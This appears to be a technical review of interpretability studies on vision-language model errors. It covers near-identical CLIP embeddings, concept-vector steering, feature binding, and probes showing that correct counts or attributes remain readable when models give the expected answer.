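If a model shown a cow assigns 60% probability to "neigh" and 40% to "moo", its image states may hardly distinguish cows from horses. Saying that the model represents the cow, or that it represents a horse, would then overstate what the states contain, which is little more than what the two animals share. Researchers have looked for such states by finding pictures that an encoder represents almost identically, and by measuring how much the directions for different properties overlap.

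### Image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically

CLIP summarises each image as one vector. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two such vectors are, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two photographs plainly differ but get nearly the same vector, CLIP has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously. Tong and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *Eyes Wide Shut?* to search two large photograph collections automatically for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They called these *CLIP-blind pairs*.

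They then wrote questions about the visible differences between the images in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right, and only GPT-4V and Gemini, of the models tested, did better than guessing.

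Similar states should produce a score below 25%, because a model that gives the same answer to both images in a pair gets half the questions right but no pair fully right.

Later encoders of the same type did better, though not by much. Tong and colleagues tested whether they could match two images with two captions, using 135 pairs of images, 15 for each of nine kinds of difference. The original CLIP matched 26 pairs (19.3%) and the best later encoder matched 53 (39.3%). An encoder with five billion parameters matched 33.3%, and higher image resolution hardly helped. Tong and colleagues found that larger models and more data helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and an object's condition. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that one pair is worth 6.67 percentage points in the score for a single kind, so these scores are very coarse.

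Training CLIP to resemble DINOv2 also has a small effect. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), this training raised one CLIP model's score from 17 to 21 of the 135 pairs.

Tong and colleagues attribute VLMs' errors to the encoder they are built on. Their evidence includes a correlation above 0.7 between CLIP's scores and LLaVA-1.5's across the nine kinds of difference, which is suggestive but rests on only nine points. They also gave the decoder DINOv2's vectors alongside CLIP's. This raised the original LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7%, but LLaVA-1.5's only from 24.7% to 28.0%. The smaller gain in LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the encoder is not the whole problem.

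### Similar vectors can still carry the difference

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, tested the encoder's role more directly with pairs of photographs that differ only in where an object is, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. CLIP's embeddings of the two photographs in a left/right pair had an average similarity above 0.99, and CLIP matched only 1.9% of the pairs with the right captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same CLIP encoder with its weights frozen, got 98.1%.

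The encoder had therefore preserved the difference between left and right. Li and colleagues show how this is possible using the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10). Their cosine similarity is 361/365, or 0.989, even though their entries are in reverse order. Subtracting the third entry from the first gives −2 for one vector and 2 for the other, so a linear probe can separate them. LLaVA-1.5 also receives more information than CLIP's matching score uses, because it takes in 576 image tokens rather than one summary vector.

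Similarity is a poor measure of confusion in the other direction too. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that in two later encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than some pairs from different classes. For example, two images of cats can be less similar than an image of a cat and an image of a dog. The paper describes this as desirable in a general-purpose encoder, which has to record much more about a picture than the class of its main object.

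The CLIP-blind pairs are harder than the left/right ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 25.3% of them correctly in Li and colleagues' tests. They therefore tried a more lenient score, in which a model passed a pair if it favoured the first answer more strongly for the first image than for the second, even if it preferred the same answer for both. LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3% on this measure, where guessing would score 50%. If it guessed on every pair it couldn't tell apart, it told apart about 47% of all pairs, nearly twice as many as it answered correctly. A decoding method that gives the image more influence over each word raised the score on the original, stricter measure to 31.3%.

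So in many of these errors, the difference reached the output but was too weak to change the answer. For the other half or so of the pairs, the image states may have lost the difference, although a better method of reading those states might still detect it.

High similarity between the model's states for the cow at dusk and for a horse at dusk is, on its own, very weak evidence that the states do not distinguish the animals. That claim becomes plausible only if probes on individual tokens also fail to distinguish them and the model's word probabilities stay the same when a horse replaces the cow. If a faint difference remains, there may be no fact about whether the state means "horse" or something broader.

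### Concept vectors and steering

Another way to study confusable states is to find a direction for each property and measure the angles between these directions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) does this in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, at the point where image tokens enter the decoder. The paper uses the term *concept vector* for a direction that encodes a property, such as "red", or a combination, such as "red square".

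Their *centroid* method needs no classifier. For "red square", they drew a single red square at 81 positions on a white background and averaged the image tokens that contained it. From this average, $\mu_c$, they subtracted the overall average $\mu$, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$\hat{v}_c = \frac{\mu_c - \mu}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert}$$

The *probe* method trains a classifier to detect the concept in pictures of many shapes and uses the direction the classifier learns. A third method, the *PCA probe*, keeps only the dimensions along which the probe directions vary most. With six colours and six shapes, it keeps ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape.

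To check whether a direction affects the model's answers, Savietto and colleagues replaced concept $A$ with concept $B$ in every image token $h$:

$$h' = h - (h^\top A)A + (h^\top A)B$$

The formula measures how much of $A$ the token contains, removes that amount, and adds the same amount of $B$. Other steering methods usually add a fixed vector whose strength the researcher has to choose.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens when the concepts overlap. Let $A = (1, 0)$ be "red", $B = (0.6, 0.8)$ be "blue" and $h = (3, 1)$ be the token. Before steering, the token's projection onto red is 3 and its projection onto blue is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. Steering removes $(3, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 1)$, and adds $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$. The result is $h' = (1.8, 3.4)$, whose projection is 3.8 onto blue and still 1.8 onto red.

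The 2.6 overstates how blue the picture is because the red and blue directions overlap. Even a purely red token, $(3, 0)$, projects 1.8 onto blue. A later layer that corrected for the overlap would recover 2.25 units of red and 1.25 of blue from $h$, since $2.25A + 1.25B = (3, 1)$. Overlap therefore doesn't destroy information by itself, but it causes problems if later layers use plain projections, or if the remaining difference is small compared with other variation in the states.

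Steering also becomes weaker as the overlap grows, so it moves a state least between the concepts that are easiest to confuse. It lowers the projection onto $A$ and raises the projection onto $B$ by the same amount, $(h^\top A)(1 - A^\top B)$. That amount is 1.2 in the example, but would be 0.15 if the overlap were 0.95.

Savietto and colleagues tested colour steering on 60 real photographs whose colour the model had named correctly, ten for each of six colours. They asked for the colour again while steering towards each of the other five, which made 300 attempts. In one demonstration, Qwen described a red rose as blue. For combinations such as "red square", they used synthetic pictures and a stricter test, in which the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still report a third. A smaller experiment changed the shapes of things in real photographs.

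| What the steering changed | Model | Probe | PCA probe | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, real photographs | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.7% | 32.2% | 84.7% |
| | InternVL2.5 8B | 61.1% | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3.7% | 16.3% | 95.7% |
| Colour and shape together, synthetic pictures | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 44.2% | 78.1% |
| | InternVL2.5 8B | 2.0% | 46.8% | 35.9% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 17.9% | 75.3% |
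| Shape, real photographs | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.3% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| | InternVL2.5 8B | 2.6% | 22% | 1.1% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 25.8% |

The colour results for centroids are impressive because the vectors came from synthetic shapes in a single shade of each colour, yet still worked on photographs with natural light. The probe results show that a probe can detect a property accurately even when steering with its direction rarely changes the model's answer. The probes detected colours in new synthetic pictures with at least 99.6% accuracy in all three models, but in two of them, steering with the probes' directions changed the answer in only 3.7% of attempts. For colour–shape combinations in Qwen, steering with a cruder probe that averaged all the image tokens and was 88.3% accurate succeeded in 53.5% of cases, while steering with a probe that was 99.9% accurate never succeeded.

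Shape matters more than colour for telling a cow from a horse, but the results for shape are much weaker. They also varied by shape. In Qwen, steering succeeded 86% of the time away from "star" but 1% of the time away from "square". Savietto and colleagues suggest that being a square differs from being a square-shaped object, such as a pool or a road sign, so vectors from isolated drawings may miss what the model uses in photographs. A "horse" vector from silhouettes could have the same weakness.

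### How overlap relates to errors

The concept vectors for two combinations overlap more when the combinations share a colour or a shape, and it matters little which colour or shape they share. The vectors for a separate set of 100 hues form a loop, as on a colour wheel, but the greens bunch together. The three models arrange the hues in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between them.

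Savietto and colleagues compared this pattern with the models' performance on two tasks. The first, *visual search*, tests whether a model can detect if a picture of coloured shapes contains a target, such as a purple heart. Half of the 4,752 pictures contained the target, along with 2 to 40 other objects, or *distractors*. For each picture, they took the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and any distractor's. They then grouped the pictures by this similarity and correlated it with accuracy across the groups.

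In the second task, the model saw 4 to 12 labelled squares and had to pick the one closest in colour to another picture, the target. The researchers measured its confidence as the logit of its chosen answer minus the average logit of the others. They compared this with how much more similar the chosen colour was to the target than the other colours were, measuring similarity first with the concept vectors and then by distance on the standard colour wheel.

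| Correlation | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector overlap and search accuracy, target present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Vector overlap and search accuracy, target absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |
| Vector similarity and confidence about colour | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Colour-wheel similarity and confidence about colour | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

When the target was present, similar distractors made the models miss it. When it was absent, they made the models report it anyway.

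The search correlations are less remarkable than they look. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between single pictures, so a correlation of −0.97 doesn't mean that overlap predicts nearly every error. The overlap score also depends almost entirely on whether at least one distractor shares the target's colour or shape, so counting shared features without looking inside the model would probably have revealed a similar trend.

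The colour task is a better test because it compares the vectors with an outside measure, the colour wheel. The vectors predicted confidence clearly better than the colour wheel. They were hardly better at predicting which square the model would choose (70–75% correct, compared with 67–72%), and for InternVL the colour wheel was slightly better. Equal steps around the colour wheel don't look equally large to people, so a more careful measure of visible similarity might reduce the vectors' advantage in predicting confidence.

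### Right properties, wrong pairing

Suppose a picture contains a red square and a green circle, and the model reports a red circle. The report combines the square's color with the circle's shape. Psychologists call this an *illusory conjunction*, and people make the same error when they have to take in a scene quickly. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes errors in which a model assigns a property to the wrong object from those in which it reports an object that isn't there, since a model can make the second kind even if it pairs properties with objects correctly.

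The error is hard to describe as one state with the wrong content, because the states that mean "there is something red" and "there is a circle" are both correct. Only attributing redness to the circle is false. In a farm photograph, a model might likewise report a saddled cow when the saddle is on the horse beside it.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let $r$, $g$, $s$ and $c$ be vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other, for red, green, square and circle. The token over the square is $r + s$ and the token over the circle is $g + c$. If the model adds the two tokens together, it gets

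$$(r + s) + (g + c) = (r + c) + (g + s)$$

which is also the sum for a red circle and a green square. The sum contains all four properties and nothing about their pairing.

Separate tokens preserve the pairing, but a later step can still lose it. Suppose the decoder detects a red circle by comparing each token with $r + c$. A red circle scores 2, while a red square and a green circle score 1 each. A decoder that uses the highest score can tell a red circle from a red square beside a green circle. One that adds the scores gets 2 for both and reports a red circle that isn't there. Crowded images make this worse because they contain more partial matches.

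A model could avoid the problem by giving every combination of properties its own unrelated direction, but then what it learned about red squares would not help it with red circles. Savietto and colleagues see binding errors as a consequence of reusing the same directions for many objects. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reuses directions in this way. The similarities between its states for coloured letters correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused directions and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate ones. When the model searched for a particular coloured letter, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape.

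The same researchers trained one copy of the model to go through a picture one object at a time, writing down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. They trained another copy to answer immediately. Both were almost perfect on new search pictures with one target, but only the first still did well when there were more targets, which should have made the task easier. Its attention to distractors also fell. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that interference between overlapping representations causes the errors. The results fit that explanation, but the first model also does much more computation and can read its answer from its own list, and either of these might explain the benefit.

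### Whether overlap caused a particular mistake

The experiments by Savietto and colleagues support a weaker claim than their statement that "the geometry we measure directly shapes behavior". They calculate the overlap between two concept vectors from pictures of single objects, so its value is the same for every later picture. The overlap can help explain why searching for a purple heart among purple stars is difficult on average, but not why a model fails on one such picture and succeeds on the next. Likewise, it can't explain why a model might mistake a cow for a horse at dusk but not at noon, because the vectors for "cow" and "horse" overlap equally at both times. Things that look alike are also likely to have overlapping vectors and to be hard to tell apart, whether or not the overlap causes the difficulty.

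The steering started from pictures for which the models had given correct answers, and it made a large, deliberate change to every image token. It shows that moving states along a direction can turn "red" into "blue", much as patching shows that a patch from another picture can change an answer. It doesn't show that natural mistakes come about this way. They may have another cause, such as the right information never reaching the final position.

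A direct test would start with a natural error and remove only the overlap. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the target is $A$ and a distractor's token is $3B = (1.8, 2.4)$, which has a projection of 1.8 onto $A$ even though the picture contains no $A$. Removing that projection leaves $(0, 2.4)$. If the model then stopped reporting the target, overlap would be a likely cause. But the removal also reduces the token's projection onto its own concept, $B$, from 3 to 1.92, which weakens the distractor. As a control, the researcher could shrink the original token by the same 36% without changing its direction. If the error disappeared when the overlap was removed but not when the token was shrunk, the overlap would be responsible rather than the loss of strength.

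In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) come closer to this by intervening on a condition in which a model actually makes errors. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes with a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the one left out. At the final prompt token, the middle layers mainly encoded that object's position, and later layers encoded its colour and shape. The model seems to find the object's position first and then its features. In a related task, swapping the position information of two objects made the model give the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases.

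The model made more errors when the objects shared a few colours and shapes, and its information about their positions was also weaker in those pictures. So the researchers replaced the final prompt token's state at layer 18 with an average state from more varied pictures in which the missing object was in the same place.

| Grid | Varied objects | Objects that share features | Objects that share features, with replaced state |
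|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is better evidence about the errors than a correlation or a steered correct answer. The inserted state was an average over many different objects in that position, so it contained little information about the colour and shape of this one. When the replacement corrected an answer, those details must have come from the picture's own image tokens. This suggests that in these cases the tokens had represented the objects separately, and the model had retrieved information from the wrong position.

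Assouel and colleagues don't know why the position information becomes weaker when objects share features. Overlap may still be the cause at an earlier step, where the model apparently matches each description in the caption to a place in the picture to work out which object is missing. A description like "red square" partly matches every red object and every square.

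## Errors where the correct answer is readable but the expected one is given

An ostrich has two legs, so a model can answer "two" for almost any photograph of an ostrich without examining its legs. "Two" is the *expected answer*, the one prior knowledge favours whatever the picture shows. If someone edits the photograph to add a third leg, most models still answer "two". Researchers have looked for a representation of the third leg in the models' hidden states and tried to make the models report it.

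### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a benchmark of such pictures. An image generator drew 91 well-known animals and added a leg to each, giving 23 birds three legs and 68 mammals five. Other pictures show an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with one star too many or too few, and chessboards missing a piece. The questions are neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?"

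Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited images. On the edited images, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the expected ones. Accuracy was 2.5% for mammals, 1% for birds and 0.4% for car logos.

The picture itself can prompt the expected answer. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when Vo and colleagues blanked out the backgrounds, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports fewer errors of this kind after masking the parts of an image that suggest the usual answer. VLMBias includes invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern, and models often reported what would fit the pattern in that cell, so an expectation can come from the rest of the picture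 without any knowledge of the world.

### Reading the true count at the last position

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* examines hidden states for 197 VLMBias pairs, each with an unedited and an edited picture. The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered correctly on 138 of the unedited pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about ostriches in general. The model still repeated its answer in 120 of 132 cases when the wording was "Count the legs of this animal," which can hardly be read that way.

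The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, at each of the model's 36 layers. Each probe takes the final prompt-token state as input and predicts a count from one to nine. The training data was 19,753 ordinary pictures of countable things, all of which the model had counted correctly. It included no edited animals, so the probes can't have learned that odd-looking ostriches have three legs. But the true count always matched the model's answer in training, so a probe that outputs "three" may be detecting three things in the picture or only the model's temporary tendency to answer "three".

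For many edited pictures, the probes favoured the true count at intermediate layers and the expected count at later ones. In 49.8% of the errors where the model gave the expected answer, the probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% at one or more intermediate layers. This figure includes only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on ordinary pictures. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, it was 62.5%.

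These percentages need a baseline. The true and expected counts usually differ by one, and the true count is considered readable if it passes 50% at a single layer, so a noisy probe would sometimes pass by chance. For a five-legged dog, one could check how often "three" passes 50%, since it is as close to the expected four as "five" is, and how often "five" passes for the unedited dog. If both were rare, the readings of "five" would probably be due to the extra leg.

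### How the edit reaches the answer

The next analysis compares each pair of pictures. Let $s$ be the probe's logit for the true count minus its logit for the expected one, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own output. Editing the picture changes these by

$$u = s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{unedited}}, \qquad M = t_{\text{edited}} - t_{\text{unedited}}$$

Across the pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in $u$ went with an increase in $M$ of 0.12 for layers 12–23 and 0.88 for layers 24–35. The association was also stronger in the later layers with the other wording of the question and in two other models.

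Some of this rise is unavoidable. In the last decoder layers, the model is about to convert the final prompt-token state into a word, so a change that affects a probe on that state will usually affect the word too.

The patching experiment provides causal evidence. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the unedited picture, replaced the final prompt token's state at one point with its state from the edited picture, and measured how far $t$ moved towards the true count.

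| Where the researchers replaced the state | Average change in $t$ |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| Within layer 27, after the attention step | 0.227 |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

The last figure follows from the design. Replacing the final prompt-token state at the top layer always reproduces the other run's output, so

$$\Delta t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{edited}} - t_{\text{unedited}} = M$$

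The full average difference between the two runs is 0.301, and the patches at earlier points show how much of it had reached the last position by then.

The difference is small. Since $e^{0.301} \approx 1.35$, the edit makes the true count about 35% more probable relative to the expected one. If the model gave "two" 98% and "three" 1% for the normal ostrich (invented figures), "three" would rise to only about 1.35% for the three-legged ostrich. A few pairs may account for much of the average. If $M$ were 5 for each of the six edited pictures that the model got right, those six would contribute 0.15, about half of the average.

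*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* correctly concludes that replacing late states shifts the answer towards the true count. However, most of the inserted states came from runs that also ended in the wrong answer. The experiment shows where the edit's slight influence arrives, but it doesn't identify a step that overrides a strong signal for "three".

The weak effects in the middle layers are poor evidence about whether the model was using its image tokens. The patch replaced only one position and left all the image tokens from the unedited picture in place, so after a patch at layer 10, later layers could still collect information from image tokens that showed two legs.

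The jump within layer 27 suggests that other positions matter, since only attention moves information between positions. Just before the attention step, the final prompt-token state accounted for 22% of the eventual difference (0.067 of 0.301), so the rest still had to come from image or question tokens. The attention step in layer 27 added 0.160, just over half of the eventual difference.

Experiments on other positions suggest the same thing. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that freezing the image-token states over an object in later layers lowers a model's confidence in its answer about that object. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), patches along a direction for spatial relations had their largest effect at layer 16 in two 7-billion-parameter models and almost none at layer 24. The information may also reach the answer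 through the question tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found that when the question followed the image, blocking attention from the answer to the question tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on yes/no questions by 5.6 points, while blocking attention to the image tokens had no effect.

Probes can often recover the true count from the final prompt token's state in the middle layers, but patching that state into another run hardly changes the answer. This suggests only that what the probes detect at that position has little influence on the answer. To test the image tokens, a researcher could replace the ones over the ostrich's legs at each layer and see at which layer this stops changing the answer.

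The researchers also fine-tuned the model on slightly altered copies of VLMBias pictures. Its accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%, and transplanting only the last 14 to 20 fine-tuned layers into the original model reproduced most of the gain. The later layers may have learned to use the extra leg, or they may have learned the answers to these particular pictures.

### Miscounted shapes

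El-Shangiti and colleagues studied miscounting mostly with drawings that have no expected answer. Four of their five datasets contain 1,170 drawings of one to nine simple shapes on a white background, and the fifth, CountBench, contains real-world images. They tested two InternVL2 models and two Qwen3-VL models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate probes to predict the true count, the count the model would give, and whether the model would be wrong, following the method that Sun and colleagues used for arithmetic.

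Most of the probes for the true count had F1 scores above 80%, and they levelled off at earlier layers than the probes for the model's own count, which did best near the top layers. The results for the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, are the most informative because it counted only 24–30% of the drawings correctly. If a probe is correct on about 80% of the drawings and the model on about 25%, the probe must be correct on at least about 73% of the drawings the model gets wrong.

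However, the probe may be estimating the number of shapes from the area they cover, rather than reading a count. The shapes have a fixed size, so more shapes cover more of the white background. Varying their size would test this.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions used by probes for the true count with those used by probes for the model's count, and found them almost at right angles for the circular and neural-network probes. They take this as evidence that the model encodes the true count in a part of the state that it hardly uses to produce its answer. But random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles, and many different weights can fit the 936 training drawings in each set. Comparing two probes trained on the *same* labels from different random starting points would provide the missing baseline.

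#### Steering towards the right number

To test whether the count directions affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B. If $w_y$ is the probe's weight vector for the true count and $w_{\hat y}$ the one for the count the model gave, they moved the final prompt-token state along

$$d = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y} \rVert}$$

Accuracy on drawings with mixed colours and shapes rose from about 27% to 46%. Steps in random directions did not improve accuracy, and large ones reduced it.

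The researchers supplied the true count in the formula, so the result shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not that the model's own state already contained the right number. Steering towards a randomly chosen wrong number would be a useful comparison. If the model then gave that wrong number just as often, the gain would come from the answer the researchers had put in.

#### Telling the model that it is wrong

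El-Shangiti and colleagues then used the error probes to decide when to ask the model again. If a probe predicted an error, they sent a second prompt that repeated the model's answer and added, "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". The table shows the results for drawings with mixed colours and shapes.

| Model | First answer | Second try when the probe predicts an error | Second try every time |
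|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 31.8% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 83.8% | 84.3% |

InternVL2-4B gained 15.6 points, the most of any model in the study, where the average gain was 5.3. But asking that model again every time worked slightly better, so its gain doesn't depend on the probe. The probe clearly mattered for InternVL2-1B, which lost accuracy when it had to reconsider every answer.

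Even there, the second answers give little sign that the models had the correct count internally. Once the first answer is ruled out, eight numbers remain, so a random choice would be right 12.5% of the time. On these drawings, a second try corrected only 8–10% of the errors that the probes had caught in InternVL2-1B. It corrected 25–31% in the two larger models, which is better than chance, but a model whose first answer was off by one would be right about half the time if it picked a neighbouring number.

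Predicting an error also doesn't require the right count. Models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so a probe can do well by detecting crowding. El-Shangiti and colleagues give this explanation themselves for the high scores of error probes on the image encoder, and it could apply to the decoder as well. The error probes for InternVL2-1B had F1 scores above 90%, but the model was wrong about 74% of the time. If the score treats errors as the class to find, a detector that always predicts an error would get

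$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.74 \times 1}{0.74 + 1} = 0.85$$

The true-count probes are therefore the better evidence that the count is present, once area and other cheap cues are out of the way.

### Redrawing the picture from the image tokens

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to reconstruct whole photographs from the last-layer image tokens of three VLMs, rather than predict a label from them. The generator trained only on real photographs, so it was unlikely to add legs that the tokens did not encode. The researchers then gave it image tokens from VLMBias animal pictures, on which all three VLMs scored close to zero.

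People found the altered number of legs in 93% of the reconstructions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 98% for the other two models. The species was also recognisable, but fine textures were blurred. The last layer's image tokens can't affect the answer because no later layer reads them. But the model computes them from the image tokens in earlier layers, so those earlier tokens must also contain the information.

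Li and colleagues conclude that the model perceives the image correctly but fails to use what it perceived. The reconstructions show that the extra leg was not lost when the image was encoded, but they don't show whether the model ever counted the legs. A photograph can show three legs without representing the number three, and image tokens that can be used to redraw an ostrich may contain its legs only in that sense. The probes in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* come closer to showing a count, because they decode numbers from the position where the answer begins.

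### A direction for trusting the picture

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 3,049 examples in which the picture contradicts common knowledge about colour, number, size, weight or surroundings. They asked each question twice, once with the instruction to consider only the picture and once with the instruction to ignore it. A model passed if it ranked the picture's answer above the usual one in the first case and below it in the second.

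Six models passed an average of 14.7% of examples, fewer than the 25% that two coin tosses would pass. They leaned towards the usual answer for number, weight and surroundings, but towards the picture for colour and size, even when they should have ignored it. One model, shown a watermelon with a red rind, called the rind red when asked for its usual colour. So models don't always prefer prior knowledge to what they see. When told to use the evidence, they did so 73.9% of the time if a sentence stated the unusual fact, but 45.7% if only an image showed it.

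The researchers patched attention outputs at the last position to find where the instruction takes effect, using pairs of runs with the same picture and question but opposite instructions. The layers that mattered were in a band in the middle to upper part of each network, such as layers 13–18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers had to use fine-tuned models because the original ones followed both instructions too rarely, so the result may reflect a skill that fine-tuning created or strengthened.

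The steering experiment returned to the original models. The researchers learned a single direction $u$ of length 1 and, with no instruction in the prompt, changed the state at the last position to

$$h' = h - (h^\top u)\,u + c\,u$$

This replaces the state's component along $u$ with a fixed amount $c$. Each model has one value of $c$ for following the picture and another for following prior knowledge. The intervention raised the share of examples passed from 14.7% to 37.7%, while using a random direction instead of $u$ lowered it to 5.9%.

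This experiment is better than steering towards a known count because it uses the same two values for every picture. The direction can't supply the information that the ostrich has three legs or that the Eiffel Tower stands in a desert. If the model gives the right unusual answer for each, the answer must come from the rest of its state.

The scoring weakens this argument because it compares only two candidate answers. A direction that only made the usual answer less likely would also pass, since "three" would then outrank "two" even if the model had never represented the third leg. Li and colleagues also have a stricter score that requires the exact words of the answer, and gains on that score would be much stronger evidence that the picture's content was available.

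### When two things usually occur together

Expectations about scenes are closer to the case of a cow in a paddock than expectations about legs are. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested whether models can tell that a construction worker is at a safe distance from an excavator. Zhou pasted the same worker close to the machine and far from it in 355 scenes, then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE" to whether the worker was in danger of being struck.

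Linear probes distinguished near from far in held-out scenes with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91. The models themselves scored the near version as more dangerous in 79% and 73% of pairs, yet they called 74% and 100% of the far scenes hazardous.

Zhou explains this with a simple model of the score, where $r$ is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one:

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

The model answers "HAZARD" if $S$ is above zero. The offset $b$ is the average score when the worker is far away, $\Delta$ is the average effect of moving the worker close, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. With invented values of $b = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$, the far scene scores 2 and the near scene scores 3. The model has used the distance, but it answers "HAZARD" both times.

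In the ostrich example, the visual evidence is also better described as outweighed than as unused. The extra leg moved the output towards "three" by an average of 0.301, but the preference for "two" was usually too strong for that to change the answer.

To find the source of the offset, Zhou removed the worker. Qwen then called only 11% of scenes hazardous, so the excavator and the prompt alone did not produce the alarms. Adding a worker anywhere in the scene had 2.4 times the effect of moving the worker close to the excavator for Qwen, and 3.2 times for InternVL. Zhou attributes this to a learned association between danger and the combination of worker and excavator. The offset may also reflect caution, since a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. Asking a harmless question about the same pictures, such as whether the worker is beside the excavator, would help distinguish these explanations.

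The probes may not have read the relation itself either. To create the far version, Zhou's method usually placed the worker at the most distant suitable position, which will often be near the edge of the image. A probe could then score well from the worker's position without comparing it with the excavator's.

Interventions on attention heads, on single neurons and along steering directions all failed to remove the false alarms. Combining Qwen's decision with the distance probe's output raised the share of safe scenes recognised as safe from 36% to 58%, at the same rate of detected hazards. The states therefore contained information that could improve the decision, but the probe had used Zhou's labels to learn how to extract it, and the model on its own may have no comparable way to read it out.

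### Does this carry over to kinds of object?

Studies fairly consistently find that when a model gets an attribute wrong, the correct value is still readable internally. Veikherman and colleagues' probes detected the right colour, material or shape in most of the errors they studied. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, compared ten VLMs on images that conflict with expectations, such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. Models that gave the wrong answer encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that gave the right one. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong, although attention to a region doesn't show what information the model took from it.

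Errors about kinds differ from these partly in where the expectation comes from. A model that answers "two" for the ostrich has probably recognised an ostrich, because it expects two legs on the basis of that recognition. A model that calls a cow a horse has no such correct identification behind its expectation, which would have to come from the scene or the question.

Counting also requires a model to find several parts and add them up, whereas it might recognise a cow in one step. In this respect, identifying an animal is more like identifying a colour, and Li and colleagues found that models tend to follow the picture on colour. If that similarity holds, expectations should cause fewer errors about what a clearly visible animal is than about how many legs it has. Unlike the edited ostrich, the cow at dusk is hard to see. Poor light could remove the evidence as well as leave more room for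 expectations.

Most experiments on object kinds test whether a model mentions an object. *PatchGate* (2026) reads object words from individual image tokens and uses them to add objects that a description would otherwise omit. This suggests that an object's kind can be readable even when the model doesn't name it, but omitting an object is a different error from misidentifying it, such as calling a cow a horse.

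*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* includes a test on RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a certain object is in the picture. When the researchers blurred the images until outlines disappeared, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. These results don't show that the unchanged answers came from expectation all along. An unchanged answer is as accurate as it was on the clear picture, so this group would be expected to score high. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object would keep all its original "no" answers and produce much the same figures.

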